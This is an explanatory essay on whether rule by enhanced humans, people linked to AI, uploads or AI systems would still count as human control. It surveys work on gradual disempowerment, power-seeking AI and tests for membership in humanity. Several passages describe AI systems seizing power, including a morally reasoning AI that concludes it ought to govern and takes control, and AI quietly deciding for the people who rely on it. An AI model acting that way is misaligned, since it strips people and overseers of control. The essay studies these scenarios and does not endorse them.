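# Whether power held by enhanced, uploaded or AI-merged humans counts as human control

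## What does it mean to say that humanity has kept or lost control?

In writing about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), disempowerment means that humanity as a whole loses the ability to command resources or influence outcomes. Human control is the opposite, a state in which the outcomes of the world's large decisions depend on what humans judge and want. Most of that writing is about two groups, people and machines. But researchers and futurists also discuss people with enhanced minds, people who think partly through an AI system, and computer copies of human brains, none of which fit easily into either group. Whether their power would count as human control depends on who belongs to humanity.

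In a hypothetical world some generations from now, a large population of unaltered humans has good houses, good medicine and elections for the town council. They use ordinary tools but have no radical enhancement, link to an AI or uploaded mind. Others make the large decisions, such as which treaties to sign, where the energy goes and whether to fight a war. Some of these decision-makers are people who have used drugs, genetic changes or implants to raise their mental abilities far above the old human range. Some do much of their thinking through an AI system. Some are uploads, minds that run on computers and began as copies of particular human brains. The rest are AI systems with no human past. This arrangement came about without conquest. People joined the first three groups by choice, and the unaltered humans gave up the large decisions because the others made better ones.

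The physicist Max Tegmark sketched similar mixtures in his book *Life 3.0*. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes his twelve futures. In one, humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences live together under property rights, and in another, humans, cyborgs and uploads share the wealth after property is abolished. Listing cyborgs and uploads alongside humans implies that they are not human, though the writer may not intend this.

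Is humanity in control in the imagined world? One reader says yes: three of the four ruling groups came out of humanity, and people have always handed their affairs on to descendants who knew more than they did. Another says no, because the beings whom everyone today would recognise as human run nothing bigger than a town council. Give both readers the complete records of that world and they would agree on who signed what, who advised whom and how it all came about. They would still disagree. (Some disputes about such a world are factual. A third reader might suspect that the AI systems do the real deciding for the people who think through them, and evidence could bear on that. The first two readers have no such evidence to wait for.)

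Current politics relies on the same undefined word. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* states that "Humanity must remain in control". Its backers range from the conservative Steve Bannon to progressives, labour unions and faith groups, as AFP reported in *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). A few enhanced humans supervising every AI system would satisfy Burnham's sentence as worded, but it is much less clear that they would satisfy the declaration's.

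Experts' definitions vary in the same way. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) lists several. In one, from a consensus document on research priorities drawn up in Singapore, AI systems come to operate "outside of human control". In another, from a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, they operate "outside of anyone's control". An AI system that answers only to an upload is under someone's control if the upload counts as a person, but it is under human control only if the upload is human.

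### The terms

Cognitive enhancement means raising a person's mental abilities with drugs, genetic selection or editing, or devices. A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that connects the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or writing signals to it. A BCI doesn't have to involve AI or enhance anyone (a paralysed patient may use one only to move a cursor).

A linked person is a human who thinks or acts partly through an AI system, which is usually called merging with AI. People often picture an implant, but the definition does not require surgery, and it is unclear how much someone must rely on an ordinary AI assistant before the term applies.

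A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. An upload is the mind that results if a particular person's brain is successfully emulated, so calling something an upload assumes that it is a mind. A posthuman is a descendant of humans, by birth or by technology, that has changed so much that it may no longer be human, though calling it posthuman doesn't settle whether it is.

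### Two accounts of disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the account that fits the imagined world most closely. It defines people as disempowered when they are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", and argues that this could happen without a revolt by machines or a sudden jump in what AI can do.

They argue that institutions serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, as when they vote, strike or boycott a company, but mostly because institutions need people. Shoppers can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and the shoppers have money to spend because they do useful work too. (By their figures, consumer spending is around 70% of US GDP and payments to labour around 60%.) States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can stall or refuse an order. A state that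 lives on oil revenue needs its citizens less and tends to respond to them less. Even a harmful ideology has so far needed living believers, which limits the harm it can do before it dies out with them. Nobody has seen a society without this dependence, so its importance is easy to miss. If AI systems take over the work and the thinking, institutions will no longer depend on people, and votes and boycotts will lose much of their force as a result.

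Kulveit and colleagues also describe a mild form of the outcome, "relative disempowerment", in which people keep their wealth and may live better than before, but their influence over the economy shrinks towards nothing. The unaltered people in the imagined world are in this position.

The main text of *Gradual Disempowerment* never specifies which beings count as human, so it leaves open whether this is humanity's condition in the imagined world. Institutions there still depend on the work and thought of enhanced people, linked people and uploads, as well as on AI systems. If those people and uploads are human, institutions still need humans and the mechanism has only partly failed; otherwise, it has failed completely. An unaltered person who wants something from the state has the same weak bargaining position either way. There is one hint of usage in the survey of earlier work, where Kulveit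 and colleagues describe the economist Robin Hanson's forecast of an economy of "uploaded humans", too fast for anyone who has not uploaded to compete in. But that phrase summarises someone else's book, so it is weak evidence of whom they would count as human.

They do list as unsolved the closely related problem of distinguishing AI that usefully augments people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) repeats the question for armed forces and adds that gradual disempowerment still lacks a formal framework that clearly defines it. For example, if one doctor uses an AI system to check a diagnosis and another signs whatever the system produces, their paperwork may look identical. Enhancement and linking raise the same difficulty within one person's mind.

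The other account concerns AI systems that take power because something is wrong with their objectives. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) divides the argument into six premises. The first four run from the feasibility of advanced AI systems that can plan to some of those systems seeking power in unintended and very damaging ways. The fifth is that this power-seeking grows "to the point of permanently disempowering ~[nearly] all of humanity", and the sixth is that such disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the chance of all six holding by 2070 at about 5%, and raised it to more than 10% in 2022. The fifth premise doesn't require a single AI system to rule, since, as Carlsmith points out, chimpanzees are disempowered even though no single human rules them.

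Carlsmith gives a partial rule for who counts as human. A group made up in central part of human agents, such as a nation or a corporation, qualifies, though this "need not imply: innocuous". Carlsmith wrote the rule for organisations and does not extend it to a linked person, who is also a composite with a human at the centre. The sixth premise uses the term "existential catastrophe", which Carlsmith takes from the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord's "humanity" includes any new kinds of moral agents (beings that can understand moral reasons and act on them) to which people give rise. So "humanity" may cover more beings in the sixth premise than in the fifth, where it is meant to contrast with AI systems.

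The imagined world does not satisfy the fifth premise as Carlsmith meant it, since no AI system there seized power. Carlsmith is concerned with disempowerment that AI systems impose; sharing power with them might even be right if people chose it knowing what they were doing. Whether humanity has lost control therefore depends partly on how the rulers came to power, as well as on who they are. It also still depends on who counts as part of humanity, because someone has to decide whose choice it was. Calling a new kind of ruler human would not make it safe. Carlsmith says the general warning about creating agents much more intelligent than ourselves applies in similar ways to new biological agents, "human or non-human".

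### Individuals, groups and the species

"Humans are losing control" can mean that individuals, some groups or the whole species are losing it. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they insist that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level. They treat individuals, coordinated groups and humanity as nested scales, and control can be lost at one scale but kept at another.

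*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) measures the risk of disempowerment for individuals, using 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. It counts a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions go against their values. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations had severe potential for this. Sharma and colleagues explain that they measured something different from what Kulveit and colleagues fear, and they measured risk rather than observed loss. An unaltered person in the imagined world could see the situation clearly, judge it by authentic values and act on them, and so not count as disempowered, while having no say in any large decision.

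Groups also gain and lose control, often at one another's expense. A government, for example, can increase its control by weakening the people it governs. In the imagined world, unaltered humans as a group have lost control of the large decisions, whether or not uploads count as human.

The claim about the species is different, because humanity has "no defined locus of authority", as Chin and colleagues put it, and no membership list. They observe that many groups that pursue goals have vague boundaries. The field of mathematics, for example, includes professors of mathematics and may or may not include retired ones. This vagueness does little harm in mathematics, because hardly anything important depends on whether retired professors count. It matters more in the imagined world, where those whose membership in humanity is in doubt hold most of the power.

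Humanity is in control only if most of the beings whose judgments and wishes settle the large decisions belong to humanity. Whether it is in control can therefore depend on who counts as part of humanity, even if the same beings go on making the decisions. If none of those beings is an unmodified human, most of them may well still belong to humanity when enhanced people, linked people and uploads are counted as part of it, but none of them do when all three groups are excluded, and humanity is then not in control.

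Even with the wide M, the answer may still be no, since one might also require that a sizable part of M have some share in D, and unaltered humans have none. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, represent human agency as a single number between 0 and 1, and they acknowledge that this leaves open how influence is distributed among people. Carlsmith's "nearly all" has a related weakness because it is a proportion. If uploads count as people, making more copies of the powerful ones lowers the proportion of humanity that lacks power, even though no unaltered person gains anything.

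Whether extinction has occurred seems easier to judge, because Sienicki and Sienicki define it biologically, as the disappearance of every living member of *Homo sapiens*. But they class it as an existential catastrophe only on the assumption that humanity's prospects would end with the species, and they concede that anyone who wants to count successors must first define continuity. In their account, people could survive and prosper while permanently disempowered, so counting survivors is even less useful for judging that outcome.

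### Human, the same person, or morally important

People arguing about who belongs to humanity often conflate whether a being is human, whether it is the same person as before, and whether it matters morally. Any combination of answers to these questions is possible.

Humanity can keep control without any particular person surviving. Nearly everyone who held power in 1900 was dead by 2000, and nobody concludes that humanity lost control in between. Power passed to people born later, and a newborn child is human and matters morally without being a continuation of any earlier person. So if an upload is not really the person whose brain was copied, that matters to that person, but it does not by itself show that power held by the upload is no longer human.

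The reverse is also possible. Suppose someone changes in small steps over centuries, remembering the previous stage at each new one, and ends up with a mind and body that share almost nothing with ours. On some views of personal identity, this is the same person throughout. Whether that person is still a human being at the end is a separate question, and the word "posthuman" expresses doubt about it.

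Moral importance extends beyond humans, since other animals, such as dogs, can suffer. Carlsmith allows that sophisticated AI systems may be moral patients (beings whose interests count for their own sake) and may have just claims to political rights, but he still regards an unintended loss of power to them as a catastrophe. These positions are consistent because we can owe a being decent treatment without counting its rule as our own. If an upload can suffer, there is strong reason not to torture or delete it, whatever its species, but this does not make its rule human control. Likewise, concluding that uploads fall outside humanity would not justify mistreating them.

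Answering yes to all three questions would not establish control. A person linked to an AI system may clearly be human, the same individual as last year and owed respect, and still be approving decisions that the system has already made.

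## What would make a changed being still part of humanity?

The two readers who disagree about the imagined world are using different membership tests, or rules for deciding which beings belong to humanity. Philosophers have proposed at least five. Three come from writing about human extinction and two from debates about when our descendants would stop being human. A test that works well for its original purpose may therefore still be a poor guide to who holds power.

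Deciding whether humanity has died out only requires knowing whether any members are left. A claim about control concerns a time when several kinds of being are alive together and some of them rule. If a test counts all of them as part of humanity, it cannot help decide whether humanity has lost control to any of them.

Unlike extinction, a loss of power can also be reversed. Sienicki and Sienicki count surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. They point out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the rules or withdraw the authority. In the imagined world, the enhanced people and the uploads may be able to reverse almost any decision, while the unaltered people may not be able to reverse any of the large ones. Whether humanity can still change course there depends on which of these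 groups belong to it.

### Biological species

The most familiar test is biological. The philosopher Finneron-Burns begins *'Humanity'* with the dictionary definition of humanity as all living human beings taken together, where a human is a member of *Homo sapiens*.

Biologists disagree about what makes a species, but Rueda, in *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, finds that most accounts include shared ancestry, similar genomes and the ability to interbreed. In nature these usually occur together. Genetic engineering could separate them, since a child of two ordinary parents might carry changes that prevented it from having children with anyone outside a small group.

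According to Bronstein's *Book review* (2010), Nicholas Agar's *Humanity's End* (2010) treats a species as a set of beings that are normally able and willing to reproduce with one another. Agar, a philosopher who opposes radical enhancement, adapts the biologist Ernst Mayr's idea that two populations become separate species when barriers to reproduction stop genes from passing between them. Roden's *The Disconnection Thesis* (2013) explains that, on this view, posthumans would exist if and only if radical enhancement had put such a barrier between enhanced people and everyone else.

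Agar holds that human art, relationships and even morality are valuable from the point of view of our own species, and that we have no evidence posthumans would share them. These reasons for caring about the species have little to do with breeding. In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, he writes that we care about Jane Austen's fiction for what we learn from it about human beings, and that many of the experiences that matter most to us assume human-level abilities.

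These reasons are about minds, but the biological test is about who can have children together. Under that test, a woman as far above us in intelligence as we are above chimpanzees would still be human if she and others like her could have children with unaltered people. A town of people with ordinary minds would not count as human if an edited gene allowed them to have children only with one another. Bronstein suggests defining the species instead as a group engaged in "a common act of social reproduction", which makes passing on a shared way of life the criterion. That is closer to what Agar values, but it is no longer a biological test.

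There are also objections to defining humanity by biological species. Bronstein doubts that the idea of a species would mean much if most reproduction took place in a petri dish. Roden takes up the philosopher Allen Buchanan's related argument that if scientists routinely moved genes across species boundaries, barriers to sexual reproduction would no longer do much to keep populations distinct. Roden adds that Mayr's concept does not apply to beings that do not reproduce sexually. These would include an upload that makes copies of itself, which is neither inside nor outside any breeding population.

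Enhancement might rarely create a barrier to interbreeding anyway. Any two people differ at about 3 million DNA base pairs (letters), as Kornienko (2025) notes in *Creating Superhumans, Disrupting Human Nature*, and a modern human and a Neanderthal would differ at roughly three times as many. Yet modern humans and Neanderthals had fertile children together, and all populations with origins outside Africa still carry some Neanderthal DNA. Kornienko doubts that enhancement could produce even 6 million differences. Scientists could deliberately create a barrier, for example by changing the genes that allow sperm and egg to recognise each other, but parents who want a clever child have no reason to ask for that. Parents would also choose different enhancements, so their children would not form a uniform group. Kornienko concludes that only a totalitarian state in control of reproduction could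 produce a separate species. Rueda is more willing to expect one, but only in the very long term.

If Kornienko is right, practically every enhanced person remains human on Agar's test, however great their abilities. That makes the test too lenient for deciding whether humans hold power. A few hundred people with minds far beyond ours could rule everyone else permanently, and their rule would count as human control because they could have children with their subjects. Perhaps it should count, but the ability to have children together seems the wrong reason.

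### Intelligence that began on Earth

In a 2013 paper on existential risk, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life" rather than as a biological species, because he saw no reason to suppose that the species concept "tracks what we have reason to value" (quoted by the research group Convergence Analysis). He argued that if our descendants evolved or modified themselves until they could no longer interbreed with people like us, this need not be a catastrophe and might be very desirable, depending on what they became.

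The town with the edited gene supports Bostrom's criticism, since it would be strange to mourn the end of humanity there. But if we don't much value species membership, it doesn't follow that we value earthly intelligence instead. Bostrom's definition depends on that second claim, and it leads to odd results.

If humanity died out and the descendants of crows built cities millions of years later, humanity would be flourishing by Bostrom's wording, because the crows' descendants would be intelligent and would have originated on Earth. Yet Bostrom had written in 2009 that the fate of such a substitute species would not strictly be part of humanity's future. Convergence Analysis avoids the problem by referring to humanity "or its descendants", which requires descent from humans, though not necessarily biological descent.

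An AI system that seizes power is a harder case, because people built it and it would count as a descendant in that looser sense. It is also intelligent and comes from Earth. Bostrom can still call the seizure an existential catastrophe without denying that the AI system belongs to humanity, since his definition of existential risk also covers the permanent and drastic destruction of the potential for "desirable future development". This is good enough for someone whose main concern is how well the future goes. But it is useless for someone asking who rules, because every possible ruler from Earth would count as part of humanity, and humanity could lose control only to extraterrestrials.

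Writers on existential risk do not use this wide sense consistently. IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* points out that Bostrom also wrote in 2002 of dangers to "humankind as a whole", and that "existential risk" more often refers to threats to our species in the broader literature. A warning about "humanity" may therefore concern a much smaller group than Bostrom's definition suggests.

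### Moral agency

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He focuses on humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons and argument. If they fail, the world loses its "capacity to push towards what is best or what is just". His "humanity" includes any new moral agents we give rise to, because they too could keep up this push.

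Ord counts the new agents as part of humanity alongside its existing members. He does not require moral agency of everyone, so babies belong to humanity although they cannot yet follow a moral argument. He also does not tie "humanity" firmly to our species in the past. In the Future of Life Institute interview *The Precipice*, he says that *Homo sapiens* has existed for 200,000 years and that a broader definition of humanity would reach back further.

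The words "give rise to" in Ord's definition exclude from humanity any moral agents that appear without our help. Convergence Analysis describes three ways such agents could appear: another species might evolve after our extinction, or on an Earth that we had abandoned, or there might be intelligent life elsewhere. Convergence Analysis accepts the strange consequence that humanity's potential could in theory be destroyed without much loss, if other moral agents would make equally good use of our part of the universe.

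Of the three tests so far, Ord's gives the most attractive reason for wanting humanity in control, which is that someone who can be reasoned with should make the decisions. Under this test, an upload that can follow an argument about justice and change what it does as a result belongs to humanity, but a machine that pursues a fixed goal whatever anyone says to it does not.

A tyrant can be a moral agent. An AI system could understand moral reasons, act on them, conclude that it ought to govern, and take power from everyone else without asking. If it was a moral agent that people had created, humanity would still be in control by Ord's test. Carlsmith's fifth premise, that AI systems disempower nearly all of humanity, would also be harder to satisfy, because the new ruler would itself be part of humanity. Ord was defining what would be lost if nobody were left to pursue the good. For that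 purpose it may not matter which moral agent pursues it, but it matters a great deal to the people who used to make the decisions.

The test would also be hard to apply, because an AI system might discuss moral reasons fluently without being guided by them. Observers would have to determine whether those reasons guided its actions before they could say whether humanity was in charge.

### Human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing

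Finneron-Burns wants a definition of humanity that includes the abilities people value but still requires human beings. She begins with the idea that philosophers often use "humanity" to mean more than the sum of living humans. Johann Frick, for instance, imagines a future in which each generation starts from scratch with no knowledge that earlier ones existed. The species survives, he says, but much of what we mean by humanity is lost. Finneron-Burns compares humanity to a forest, which outlives every tree in it but lasts only if new trees grow.

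She then works through several cases in which either the species or humanity seems to exist without the other. In the first, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and reproduce but cannot rebuild the population. *Homo sapiens* still exists, but nobody who worried about extinction would take much comfort in that. She concedes that the boundary is vague, since there is no exact number of people below which humanity ends.

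Finneron-Burns's next case is a virus that removes people's ability to reason. Billions of people may survive, but they have no complex language, art or science. In another version, people lose their intelligence because they depend so heavily on technology. If humanity has ended in these cases, it must have consisted partly in what people could do. She connects this with a view, described by the philosopher Derek Parfit, that extinction would be so bad mainly because it would prevent future achievements in science, art and moral progress.

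Finneron-Burns describes a case she calls Hell on Earth, in which everyone lives a wretched life, perhaps because of a ruined climate or a totalitarian world government. People still reason, but they do not flourish. Flourishing might be part of what humanity is, in which case humanity has ended, or it might be what makes humanity valuable, in which case humanity continues without its value. She thinks most people would deny that humanity had survived, and she includes flourishing in her definition.

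These cases might suggest defining humanity only by its abilities and achievements, but Finneron-Burns argues that the body matters too. She considers a future in which everyone uploads and the biological species ends. The uploads do science, make art, feel emotions and have plenty of leisure. If only abilities and flourishing matter, humanity has survived, and she reads Bostrom and Ord as accepting this. On her definition, humanity consists of human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, so it ends when uploads or AI systems replace people, even if the replacements can do everything people did.

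Finneron-Burns's requirements of reason and culture are relevant to power. Kulveit and colleagues describe an extreme case in which culture develops too fast for people to understand, and AI systems use most people as resources in cultural battles they can barely follow. These people have human bodies and may be numerous, but they consume a culture that others produce. Under a definition of extinction based on species alone, this would not be a warning sign, but it would be under Finneron-Burns's definition because much of what she includes in humanity would be disappearing.

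Flourishing is less helpful. If people made every large decision themselves but decided so badly that everyone was miserable, humanity would have ended by Finneron-Burns's definition, even though humans were plainly in control. Conversely, the unaltered people in the imagined world have bodies, reason, culture and comfortable lives, but no power. Flourishing also describes a population better than an individual. Nobody stops being human by becoming unhappy, so anyone using her definition to sort individuals has to rely on the body and the capacity for reason.

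### Williams and the appeal to kinship

Finneron-Burns argues that the body can matter even if an upload can do everything a person can. She draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams's distinction between what matters from the point of view of the cosmos and what matters to us. It makes no difference to the cosmos whether humans or robots write symphonies, but it can still matter to us that humans write them, because we feel kinship with our own kind.

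In *The Human Prejudice*, Williams considers the idea that human beings have an absolute importance in the universe dead, or nearly so. He denies that this makes favouring humans a prejudice like racism or sexism. In a summary reproduced in *Bernard Williams* (2013), he says that the accusation itself rests on projecting human attitudes onto the universe. He argues that the only way forward is to reason from what we care about and "to consider who might belong with 'us'". If beings from another world attacked us, he thought, the only question left would be "Which side are you on?" Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) quotes this question and his warning that hopes of improving ourselves can come dangerously close to self-hatred.

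Critics have replied that people can object to human privilege without taking the point of view of the cosmos. A set of course notes, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, points out that a person who thinks humans are no more important than other creatures, or who takes the other creatures' side, is also judging from a human point of view. If so, Williams's humanism looks like loyalty to a group, and it needs defending as any such loyalty does. The argument has continued in the debate about enhancement, where Julian Savulescu attacked Williams's position at length and Patrone (2013), in *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’*, defended it.

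Williams is more useful than the writers on extinction for questions of power. Taking sides makes sense only when several parties have interests that may conflict, as they may in the imagined world. An unaltered farmer there could grant that the uploads are wise, moral and happy and still object that they are not her people.

But kinship gives less support to a fixed boundary than Finneron-Burns needs. It depends on what people feel, and feelings differ. A man whose mother has uploaded, and who talks to her every evening, may feel closer to her than to any stranger with a body. If many people came to feel this way, the same appeal to kinship would bring uploads into humanity. There is also a difficulty about who "we" are. If uploads are among those discussing the matter, they can consult their own sense of kinship and reach a different answer, and excluding them from the discussion assumes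 what the test was meant to decide. (Finneron-Burns could reply that she is speaking for people now, before any uploads exist. That reply works for a decision about whether to create them, and less well for a judgment about a world that already contains them.)

### Dependence on a shared system

Roden distrusts any list of essential human properties, because scientific explanations of how living things or societies arise don't rely on essences. Biologists explain a species by its history and by the relations among particular organisms, and Roden wants to treat humanity in a similar way. He thinks a being belongs to humanity by being part of a larger whole, roughly as an organ is part of an animal.

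Roden calls the whole the Wide Human, a planet-wide network of biological people together with their languages, laws, cities, tools and computer systems. Members of *Homo sapiens* are "narrowly human", and he argues that they could not have become what they are without the rest of the network. Dairy farming, for example, gave an advantage to adults who could digest milk, and so changed the bodies of the farmers' descendants. People also have to learn to do arithmetic with large numbers, using numerals and routines such as long division that others worked out before them.

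Something is widely human for as long as it depends on this network to keep functioning and contributes to the network's operation. Toothbrushes qualify because people make and use them, and have cleaner teeth as a result. Roden accepts that mobile phones and domesticated animals qualify too.

He needs a separate account of descent, because our successors may not be our biological children. He defines it recursively, which means that he first identifies an initial generation and then gives a rule for reaching every later one. An entity is a wide human descendant if it results from a technically mediated process whose cause is either:

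- (A) a part of the Wide Human, whether that part is biological, technological or a mixture, or
- (B) another wide human descendant.

If engineers build an AI system, it is a descendant by clause A. If that system designs a second one, and the second designs a third, both are descendants by clause B. The chain can be any length and can include enhanced children, uploads and machines in any order.

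Being a descendant is not enough to make something human. According to what Roden calls the disconnection thesis, a wide human descendant is posthuman if and only if:

- (I) it has ceased to belong to the Wide Human as a result of technical alteration, or
- (II) it is a wide descendant of such a being.

A being leaves the network when it gains the ability to function and replicate independently of it, or in Roden's word goes "feral". AI systems have not done this, Roden wrote in 2013, because people have to build and maintain them and other human artefacts have to power them. (Clause II has an awkward consequence. If a feral machine built something that came to depend on the human network and to work within it, that thing would be both widely human and posthuman.)

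A being therefore leaves humanity by becoming independent of it, not by becoming more intelligent. A brilliant AI system that would stop working without its power company is still part of humanity. A fairly unintelligent machine that could mine its own ore and build copies of itself would not be, though Roden thinks beings with reduced abilities are unlikely to manage this. Leaving humanity need not be an improvement, either. Roden's example is the Borg of *Star Trek*, who are formidable as a collective but whose individual members have lost the ability to reflect and act for themselves.

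Separation could also happen slowly and incompletely. Roden imagines descendants who share a rich form of thought that doesn't use language and who gradually lose the ability to hold beliefs that a sentence could express, such as the belief that Lima is in Peru. They might become unable to take part in human society, or humans in theirs, though a few who could think in both ways might keep up some contact.

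Roden says that biological humans are for now "obligatory" parts of cities, financial markets and fleets of warships, which cannot run without them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people largely because they depend on people in this way. If a ruler no longer depended on anyone else, that would be an important change under both Roden's test and Kulveit and colleagues' theory.

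Roden's test may still count AI systems as part of humanity some time after people have lost the bargaining power that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The test requires a being to depend on the network, which consists of machines as well as people. If AI systems ran the power stations, repaired one another and made every large decision, people would already have lost that bargaining power. But if each system still relied on the others and on the old network of roads and cables, none could function alone, so by the letter of the definition they might all still belong to the Wide Human. An AI dictator that needed human technicians to keep it running would also belong, as would ordinary objects such as toothbrushes. Roden was trying to define when something new has separated from us, and he did not claim that belonging to the Wide Human confers authority.

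### The five tests applied

The table gives the result of each test for the four kinds of being that rule the imagined world. "Inferred" marks a cell where the author did not directly address that kind of being, so the answer applies the author's general rule. The entries for uploads and AI systems under Bostrom's and Ord's tests agree with Finneron-Burns's reading of those tests. The AI systems here have no human past, and the uploads are assumed to be minds, as the term "upload" requires.

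A linked person belongs to humanity under all five tests, usually without difficulty, because the person has human ancestry, a human body, a mind and a place in society. None of the tests requires that the person make the decisions rather than the AI system. The tests differ on uploads and AI systems, but each treats the two alike. Agar's and Finneron-Burns's tests exclude both because they depend on biology, while the other three can admit both.

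| Test | Enhanced person | Linked person | Upload | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological species (Agar) | In, unless a reproductive barrier separates enhanced people from others | In (inferred) | Out (inferred) | Out (inferred) |
| Earth-originating intelligent life (Bostrom) | In | In (inferred) | In (inferred) | In (inferred) |
| Humans and the new moral agents they create (Ord) | In (inferred) | In (inferred) | In, if a moral agent (inferred) | In, if a moral agent (inferred) |
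| Human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing (Finneron-Burns) | In, while the body is still human (inferred) | In, while the person can still reason (inferred) | Out | Out |
| Part of the Wide Human (Roden) | In, until able to function outside the network | In, until able to function outside the network (inferred) | In, until able to function outside the network (inferred) | In, until able to function outside the network |

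## Does cognitive enhancement take a person outside humanity?

Enhanced people have a strong claim to be human. They have human parents and human bodies, and they pass all five tests unless the enhancement is extreme. The enhancements people can buy in 2026 are all modest.

### How large the gains are

Embryo selection has advanced the most. During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a laboratory reads the DNA of several of a couple's embryos. A company then gives each embryo a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants, and the parents use the embryo with the highest score. The gain is the difference between that embryo's predicted result and the average for all the couple's embryos, which is what choosing at random would give on average.

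Clinics have tested embryos for single mutations and abnormal chromosomes for over two decades, but testing for complex traits is more recent, according to Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*. That paper, by Karavani and colleagues (2019), estimated that selecting embryos would add about 2.5 IQ points on average.

The geneticist Sasha Gusev goes through the calculation in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*. Genetic variation among siblings is only about half of that in the whole population, so a score has less to work with inside one family. IQ has a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 15 points, and the expected gain is roughly

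15 × k × √(v/2)

where k depends on the number of embryos (about 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten) and v is the share of the variation in IQ that the score can explain without help from differences between families. Gusev took 0.14 as the highest v that any score of this kind could reach, which gives 6 points from ten embryos. For comparison, one person's result typically changes by 8 points between two tests a month apart. Extra embryos also help less and less. Selecting for education, parents could expect about ten extra months of schooling from ten embryos, but they would need a thousand embryos to gain another ten months.

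Newer estimates are higher. The company Herasight expects six extra points from five embryos, according to *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*. By the formula, that requires a v of about 0.24, well above Gusev's ceiling. Measurement error may explain much of the disagreement. Large genetic studies often rely on intelligence tests that take a few minutes and give noisy results, and a genetic score predicts someone's result on one short test less well than it predicts their underlying ability. If the tests have a reliability of 0.6, correcting for the noise raises 0.14 to about 0.23.

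Another company, Nucleus Genomics, advertises a larger figure, saying its AI can find differences of 14 IQ points among a couple's embryos. Komando (2026) reports this claim along with warnings from fertility doctors and geneticists. If 14 points separate the highest-scoring embryo from the lowest, choosing the highest would gain only about 7 points over the average. Nucleus also screens for around 2,000 hereditary diseases, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026).

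Critics doubt that families will get even these amounts. Lin and colleagues point out in *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs* that part of what cognitive scores predict comes from differences between families. Those differences don't help in choosing between siblings. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM) also describes practical problems in *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025). Many IVF cycles produce too few embryos for a ranking to matter, most of the data come from adults of western European origin, and nobody can check a prediction about adult life until the children grow up. ASRM advises clinics not to offer polygenic screening for disease yet, and says nobody should use it to select for traits such as intelligence. Polyakov says in *Want a tall, smart child?* (2026) that the likely benefits are minimal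 and the risks are real.

Editing an embryo's genes could in principle do more, because parents would not be limited to the combinations that chance produced. So far, progress has been with single genes. Moran reports in *Columbia researchers use base editing to modify human embryo genome* that Columbia University scientists have made precise changes to human embryos by base editing, which avoids the chromosome damage that conventional CRISPR editing causes by cutting both strands of DNA. The start-up Origin Genomics hopes to prove that the benefits of correcting disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks, according to Stein (2026), in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies*. Raising intelligence substantially would require a great many edits to one embryo. Herasight's Jonathan Anomaly says in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for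 Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* that editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away".

Stimulant drugs act immediately but have small effects. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts et al., 2020) pooled the results of trials in people with no diagnosis. Methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, improved performance by about a fifth of a standard deviation and modafinil by about an eighth, while amphetamine had no clear effect. In an experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2023), people on these drugs put more effort into difficult packing puzzles, but the quality of that effort fell.

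### Posthuman capacities and radical enhancement

Philosophers usually have much larger changes in mind. In *Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008), Bostrom defines a posthuman as a being with at least one general capacity that greatly exceeds the maximum any current human could reach without new technology. The capacities he considers are healthy lifespan, cognition and emotion.

The bar for posthuman capacity is high because it is set by the most able people alive, not by the average. If every family used embryo selection for ten generations, or about 300 years, and each generation added six IQ points to the last, the average would reach 160 on today's scale. Roughly a quarter of a million living people already score at least that high, if scores follow a normal distribution, so the average person would still have no posthuman capacity.

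Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, describe a faster route. Scientists would grow eggs and sperm from the stem cells of selected embryos, combine them into new embryos and select again, repeating this for several generations in the laboratory before anyone was born. They estimate that ten rounds could add at most about 130 IQ points. A gain that large might produce a posthuman capacity, but no clinic can perform the procedure.

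Bostrom does not think that having such a capacity must end a person's humanity. He allows that a posthuman could be one kind of human, on a broad view of what being human involves. Agar is more worried. He defines radical enhancement as improving important abilities to levels that "greatly exceed what is currently possible for human beings" (quoted in Rueda). He accepts moderate enhancement, which keeps people within or close to the existing range.

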